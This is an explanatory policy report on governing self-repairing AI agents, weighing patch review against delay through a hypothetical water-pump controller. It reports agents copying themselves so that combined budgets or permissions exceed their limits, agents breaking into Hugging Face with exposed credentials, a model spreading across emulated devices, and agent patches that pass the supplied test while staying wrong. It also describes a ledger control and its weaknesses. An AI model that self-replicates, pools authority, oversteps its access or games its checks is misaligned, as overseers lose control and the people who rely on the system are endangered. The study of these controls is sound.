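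Foreign hosting is another gap, because an agent refused in one country can rent from a provider in another that does not screen its customers. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud companies, are not among the six signatories of the September accord, so even its voluntary commitments do not cover them.

The main advantage is that a small regulator would supervise a few dozen large providers instead of thousands of operators. The providers would do most of the checking and would need a clear rule about which customers to refuse. Without one, they might turn away harmless automated systems because checking them costs more than the rent they bring in.

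### Stopping copies from gaining authority

Software can also limit what a copied or modified agent may do. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) starts from an example in which such limits fail. An agent has permission to spend 100 units and run one process. It makes two modified copies, and a checker approves each copy because neither exceeds the original's limits. Together the copies can spend 200 units and run two processes.

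The proposed remedy is a ledger outside the agents' reach. A gatekeeper program checks the ledger before allowing any protected action. If an agent has spent s of its original budget B and then creates two successors, their allowances a₁ and a₂ must satisfy a₁ + a₂ ≤ B − s. For example, if the pump controller had a nightly budget of $100 and had spent $30 before copying itself, the two copies would share $70.

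- When a new version replaces an old one, the ledger cuts off the old version and activates the new one in a single step, so the two can never act at once.
- When an operator restores last week's version, it counts as a new agent and does not recover money that last week's version spent.
- When an operator revokes an agent's authority, every descendant loses the authority it inherited. A copy that was offline finds this out the next time it tries a protected action.

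The ledger also prevents copies of the controller from gaining extra power by combining their permissions. One copy might be allowed to read customers' addresses and another to send messages outside the utility, so together they could leak addresses that neither could leak alone. Zhu and Wang therefore authorise complete actions, such as sending a particular kind of data to a particular destination.

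Zhu and Wang prove that the rules hold if the ledger is secure and every protected action reaches the gatekeeper. In tests, two implementations each gave the intended answer in all 32 prepared cases. The scheme also worked when wrapped around two existing self-modifying agents, with one change to each. This is good evidence that the software follows its own rules, but weak evidence that it would stop a determined agent, since the cases were prepared in advance. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using exposed credentials and unknown flaws, and actions taken that way may never reach a gatekeeper. Zhu and Wang are both affiliated with Accentrust, a company that may have a commercial interest in such controls.

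The scheme works equally well with open-weight models, because the authority belongs to the account, not the model. A copy on a foreign server could not command the pumps without a valid entry in the ledger, though it could still do anything that doesn't depend on the ledger, such as attacking a stranger's computer. The regulator's role would be small. It could make such a ledger a licence condition and have an auditor attempt forbidden actions, such as starting a second copy with a full budget.

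### Enforcement across borders

A regulator can most easily act against a foreign system through someone in its own jurisdiction. The EU AI Act applies to providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU, and it requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative there. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill on liability, would require foreign developers to name an agent who can receive court papers, according to Steptoe's tracker.

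A representative gives a court someone to notify, but may not have the money to pay a judgment. If the engineering firm were based abroad and ignored the judgment, the householders might collect nothing. A stronger rule would bar utilities from buying a controller unless its maker had both a local representative and insurance, because a utility cannot move its pumps to another country to avoid the rule.

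Duties placed on buyers cannot apply to a system that nobody bought. For such a system, regulators depend on domestic banks and network operators to refuse service, or on the cooperation of the country where the servers are. Money is also short. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June order relies on existing budgets, and that it is unclear how agencies will pay for new work or which of them should do the technical testing. It adds that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

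The June action worked because Anthropic is an American company that could switch off its own servers. GLM-5.2, the model that spread across emulated devices in Anthropic's October test, comes from a Chinese developer. A letter from the Commerce Department could not have recalled copies people had already downloaded.

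## What do restrictions cost, and when do they make systems less safe?

Restrictions on self-repair make a system less safe when an unrepaired fault is more dangerous than the repair. Review catches some bad repairs, but the fault remains until the review ends. A short review adds little risk for most software flaws, because no attacker is known to have used them. If attackers are already using a flaw, ten days of review can lead to more damage than a bad patch would. Approval rules also discourage some new products, though the best studies of this effect concern medical devices and data protection, not AI.

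### Comparing a bad repair with an open fault

Suppose the pump controller has written a patch, and the engineering firm can install it tonight or have someone review it first. Review pays when

(a − r)B > h·d·H + c

- a is the chance that an unreviewed repair causes serious harm, and r is the chance after review.
- B is the cost of that harm.
- h is the chance per day that the open fault causes harm, and H is the cost of that harm.
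- d is the length of the review in days, and c is what the review itself costs.

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is the harm that delay allows plus the reviewer's fee. In an invented example, a is 2%, r is 0.5%, B is $2 million, H is $1 million, d is ten days and c is $5,000.

| | h = 0.1% a day | h = 0.5% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that review prevents | $30,000 | $30,000 |
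| Harm from ten days' delay | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of the review | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Better choice | Review | Install tonight |

The two choices are equal when h is 0.25%. At 0.5%, review would still be the better choice if it took less than five days, so a legal deadline for the reviewer can matter as much as the duty to review. If the reviewer approves everything without reading it, r equals a, and the firm bears the delay without any benefit.

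The firm can sometimes change these numbers. A pre-approved change plan brings d close to zero for the repairs it covers, and disconnecting the vulnerable part during the review lowers h. If the arguments about loss of control are right, B could be enormous for a very capable agent, and review would nearly always be worthwhile.

### How often are AI-written repairs wrong?

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, the largest competition in automatic patching, from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked on real open-source software for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the software (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026).

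The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* by ARPA-H, the health research agency that co-funded the contest. The 43 patched flaws are 80% of those the systems found and 68% of all those planted, although DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified". DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives an average patching time of 45 minutes and a cost of about $152 for each successful task. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for them, all in Java and none in C, a language common in industrial controllers.

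For most teams, more than 75% of submitted patches were correct. For two teams, only 31.7% and 23.3% were correct, mainly because their systems sent bursts of invalid submissions on a few tasks. This is another reason for the pump controller to stop patching and call an engineer, for example after several failed patches in a row.

Several of the competing systems could not keep themselves running. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to differences in stability. One system's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered, and two others may have stalled because a single project needed about a terabyte of disk space.

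More recent agents write patches that look better than they are. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. Each agent received the code and an input that made the program crash. The study then tried related inputs that exploit the same flaw and checked whether the program still behaved correctly in normal use.

| Agent | Survives the supplied input | Survives related inputs too | Passes every check |
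|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |

In one of the researchers' examples, a patch passed the simple test but was still wrong. Part of a Ruby interpreter was packaging data incorrectly, and another part crashed when it read the data. The human developers corrected the packaging. The agent instead added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped that crash but left the program able to produce wrong answers without warning. A pump controller patched this way could keep running on false pressure readings.

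These failure rates are probably higher than those for ordinary flaws, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause is not at the point of the crash. Companies have also released stronger models since the test. However, the researchers cite an analysis of two other systems in which 16% to 38% of patches were wrong despite passing every automatic check.

The success of AI-written patches also depends on the type of flaw. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) examined 319 AI-written patches for 64 Java flaws and found fix rates ranging from 0% for input validation to 45% for infinite loops. The agents in *PatchBench* did much better overall, though on different flaws. For a controller that depends on sensors, there is good reason to require human review of input-validation patches.

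People also write bad patches, so it would be unfair to compare AI repairs with flawless human work. In a small pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), people working without AI produced effective fixes in seven of 16 attempts and ran out of time in five. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

None of these studies measures *a* directly, because most wrong patches do not cause serious harm. Among the best agent's patches that passed the test on the supplied input, about 39% failed a later check. If one in 20 of those caused serious harm, *a* would be about 2%, as in the worked example. The one-in-20 figure is a guess, and a utility would need its own records to replace it.

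A controller could do some of this checking quickly before installing a patch, since generating extra inputs took the researchers only about 20 minutes of computing per flaw. It could not copy the whole procedure, because the researchers compared each patched program with a version they had already fixed correctly. The controller could instead compare its own behaviour on normal readings before and after the patch, but only if the patch was not supposed to change that behaviour.

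The formula also leaves out ineffective patches, which strengthen the case for review. At h = 0.5%, an open flaw costs $5,000 a day in expected harm. If a fifth of unreviewed patches fail to close the flaw, the expected cost is $1,000 a day until somebody notices. Review costs $55,000 in delay and fees, while installing tonight costs $30,000 in extra harm from bad patches plus that $1,000 a day. If nobody would notice a failed patch for more than 25 days, review is the better choice, assuming the reviewer catches every ineffective patch.

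### How often do attackers use an open flaw?

Attackers use only a small share of published flaws. The security firm VulnCheck traced 442 of the year's 93,450 published flaws to Anthropic's researchers and models, and attackers had used two of those 442 (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). VulnCheck had earlier put the share for AI-discovered flaws in general at about 1% (Poireault, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, 2026).

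If attackers use 1% of flaws within a year, the average chance that they start using a given flaw on any one day is about 0.003%, and the chance that they use it against a particular utility is lower. In the worked example, a ten-day delay would then cost about $300, far less than the benefit of review. The true chance may be somewhat higher, since these counts include only attacks that somebody noticed, and many of the flaws are only a few months old.

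The number of exploited flaws is rising, but more slowly than the number of published ones. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had already exploited one of them. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

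The danger from a flaw depends on who knows about it, so an average is a poor guide to any one flaw. Greig reports that attackers may be using AI to compare patched software with the old version and work out how to attack people who have not updated, so the danger can jump on the day a vendor publishes its patch. A rule that makes each utility wait for approval after publication leaves the flaw open when it is most dangerous, whereas a regulator's review before publication delays everyone while few attackers know about the flaw.

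### When reviewers fall behind

The formula treats the length of a review as fixed, but reviews take longer when repairs arrive faster than people can check them. Anthropic has had this difficulty with Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its models to find flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings, with 4,866 marked as reported to the software's maintainers and 217 as fixed. In October, the company said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

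The count of 217 probably understates how many flaws the project has fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can see only the open-source part, so the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Still, the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes between early September and early November, which shows that finding flaws had become much faster than dealing with them.

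A small shortage of reviewers can reverse the result of the formula. Suppose a team can review 50 patches a week and 60 arrive. After a year, 520 patches are waiting, and a new one will wait about 73 days. At h = 0.1%, where a ten-day review was worthwhile, review now costs $73,000 in delay to prevent $30,000 of harm. An agency that required licenses for self-repair without enough staff to review the patches would impose this delay by law.

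Some of the reviewers' work is valuable, however. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. A controller that patched these nonexistent faults would risk a bad patch for no benefit. If 19 in 34 of its alarms were false, the expected harm from delay at h = 0.5% would fall from $50,000 to about $22,000, and a ten-day review would be narrowly worthwhile after all.

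### The October PHP emergency

PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, had two critical flaws that could let an attacker take over a server. Caution in handling them caused harm, and rushed repairs fell short. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024. The security team considered several fixes but needed consensus, and "feared the repercussions of shipping the wrong choice". Work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls a structural failure.

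On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif showed that an attacker could exploit the flaw, and OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day. The PHP team worked in secret with large web hosts and released a fix 71 days later, on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempted attacks came on 17 October and that mass activity began soon after the release. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the November update repaired an incomplete fix.

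The embargo seems to have worked fairly well. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, found that it largely held and that the first wave of mass break-ins many had expected did not arrive. He attributes this partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit, and warns that many servers remain unpatched.

If the pump controller's remote dashboard ran on PHP, a rule requiring ten days' review of every patch would have left it exposed until 31 October, while attackers were trying to exploit the flaw everywhere. A controller allowed to install the fix that night would have been safer, even though the fix was incomplete. This supports an emergency exception that lets vendor patches for flaws under attack be installed first and reviewed afterwards. It gives much weaker support to letting the controller write its own emergency patch, since PHP's own experts needed more than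 one attempt. The delay came from a small team with little money and a consensus rule, not from any law.

Neglect can leave software unpatched for much longer than any likely review would take. An official at ARPA-H said that health care organisations take 491 days on average to patch software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. She did not explain the figure, and water utilities may differ. But if a utility took about as long, a controller that waited ten days for approval would be a large improvement. If a rule cost so much that the utility kept its old system instead, the utility would be far less safe.

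### Irreversible harm and repairs that spread

The value of review depends as much on how easily the utility can undo a bad repair as on how often repairs go wrong. If engineers can reverse a bad patch within minutes and B falls to $200,000, review prevents only $3,000 of harm, which is less than the reviewer's fee. If a bad patch could contaminate the water and B rises to $10 million, review prevents $150,000 of harm and pays for itself even at h = 0.5%.

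The open fault could also cause irreversible harm. If an attacker could use it to contaminate the water, H would again be $10 million, and ten days' delay would cost $500,000. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a reason for review only when the repair is more likely than the open fault to cause that harm, but it is always a reason to keep a backup control that neither the patch nor the attacker can reach.

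A faulty repair can also spread to many systems. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Suppose the engineering firm sends the same patch to 200 controllers. All 200 also have the open flaw, so both sides of the formula are multiplied by 200 and the answer does not change much. It does change if simultaneous failures do more harm than separate ones, for example because there are too few repair crews.

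A staged release is often better than either extreme. The firm could install the patch on two controllers, watch them for a day, and then update the other 198. The table uses h = 0.5% and assumes that the one-day trial catches as many bad patches as a ten-day review.

| Policy for 200 controllers | Expected cost if each failure costs $2m | Expected cost if simultaneous failures cost $6m each |
|---|---|---|
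| Install everywhere tonight | $8.0m | $24.0m |
| Review for ten days, then install everywhere | $12.0m | $16.0m |
| Try on two controllers for a day, then install | $3.1m | $7.0m |

The assumption about the trial is generous, because a day on two controllers might reveal a missing pressure limit but not a fault that appears only in a hard frost. The last column also assumes that attackers hit controllers one at a time. If an attacker could hit all 200 at once and cause $3 million of damage at each, ten days' review would cost $36 million, and immediate installation would again cost less than the review.

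### What approval rules do to innovation

Economists have good evidence that approval rules reduce the number of new products, but none of their main studies is about software that repairs itself. Medical devices are the closest comparison, because makers need permission before selling them.

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compares approval times for the first maker of a new kind of high-risk medical device with those for later makers. Pioneers waited about 34% (7.2 months) longer. Stern estimates that this delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, and approvals became faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a category.

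Parker Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* uses a stronger design for identifying cause and effect. When the FDA moves a type of medical device into a lower risk class, its approval requirements become lighter while those for similar devices stay the same. Rogers compared the two groups before and after the change. In the deregulated types, innovation increased and more new firms entered, especially small and inexperienced ones, and prices fell for procedures that used the devices. Serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not measurably rise.

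Rogers attributes the safety result to liability. The FDA's strictest form of approval protects makers from many state lawsuits, and a device loses that protection when it moves to a lower class. The finding therefore supports replacing approval with liability in some cases, not simply removing approval. The FDA also chose which devices to deregulate, presumably types it already understood, whereas a coding agent that rewrites pump software has no comparable record.

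The benefits of requiring approval can also outweigh the drawbacks. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents, which needed less testing to reach the market in Europe than in the United States. Their model compares the value of earlier access with the value of knowing which stents work. They found that the US requirements were close to optimal for this market and that the EU would have gained from more testing. The result depends on their model of how doctors learn about a product, but it is a useful correction to studies that count only new products.

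The effects of the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), look larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of apps left the store when the law took effect, and the entry of new apps fell by half. Because the law applied to nearly the whole store at once, the study had no clean comparison group, and other changes at Google could explain part of the fall.

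The direction of these results probably transfers to self-maintaining systems, but the sizes do not. The GDPR imposes duties on everyone who handles personal data and does not require approval of each product. A stent maker changes its design far less often than a coding agent changes code. Both sets of studies also count new products, and nobody seems to have measured how approval affects the speed or quality of repairs, which is the central question for the pump controller. A pilot could answer this by randomly assigning similar utilities to immediate repair or prior review and comparing their faults.

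### Large firms, volunteers and work abroad

Critics of licensing argue that it protects large companies, and arithmetic supports them. Suppose approval costs $500,000 a year. For a firm that sells 200 controllers a year at $150,000 each, this adds $2,500 to the cost of each one, or less than 2% of the price. For a new rival that sells five, it adds $100,000 to the cost of each.

Data protection provides similar evidence. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small ones, which raised market concentration by 17%. However, the overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

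Legislators can exempt small firms, as California does with its revenue threshold for AI developers. This protects new entrants but gives firms a reason to stay small. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studies French labour rules that become much stricter at 50 employees. Firms just below the limit innovated less, and the paper estimates that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by a little over 5%. A public subsidy for a small firm's first assessment would give firms less reason to stay small than an exemption does, because each firm could use it only once.

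The concern about open-source developers is stronger, because many have no revenue to pay for compliance. The PHP Foundation says its security team had dealt with more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports since July, and Whittaker notes that reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. A licensing duty on such a team would take time from repairs. Putting the duty on the company that builds and sells the controller avoids most of this, provided the company cannot pass the paperwork back to volunteers. Public money can help more directly. The first sign of the PHP flaw emerged during work on an audit funded by Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency.

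Whether rules drive work abroad depends on what they regulate. A rule about operating the controller gives makers little reason to leave, because it applies to domestic and foreign makers alike. Investment moves more easily. An early version of *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) used US ventures as a comparison and estimated that EU technology ventures had 17.6% fewer deals than they would have had without the law. The estimate covers only the law's first months, and fewer deals in Europe do not prove that the same work moved to the United States.

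Supporters of regulation reply that clear rules help people adopt new technology. This is plausible for water utilities, most of which cannot test a coding agent themselves. If 200 utilities each spent $50,000 on their own tests, the total would be $10 million, and one shared assessment at $500,000 could replace much of that spending. A shared assessment could also help an unknown firm compete with a famous one, because buyers would have better evidence than reputation.

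The argument holds only for clear rules. Stern found that approvals were faster where the FDA had published objective guidelines, which suggests that part of the burden comes from not knowing what the regulator wants. A rule that listed the permitted repairs, the required tests and a deadline for the regulator's answer would give the engineering firm something to design for. Under a vague duty to keep self-repair safe, the firm would still bear most of the cost but get little of the benefit.
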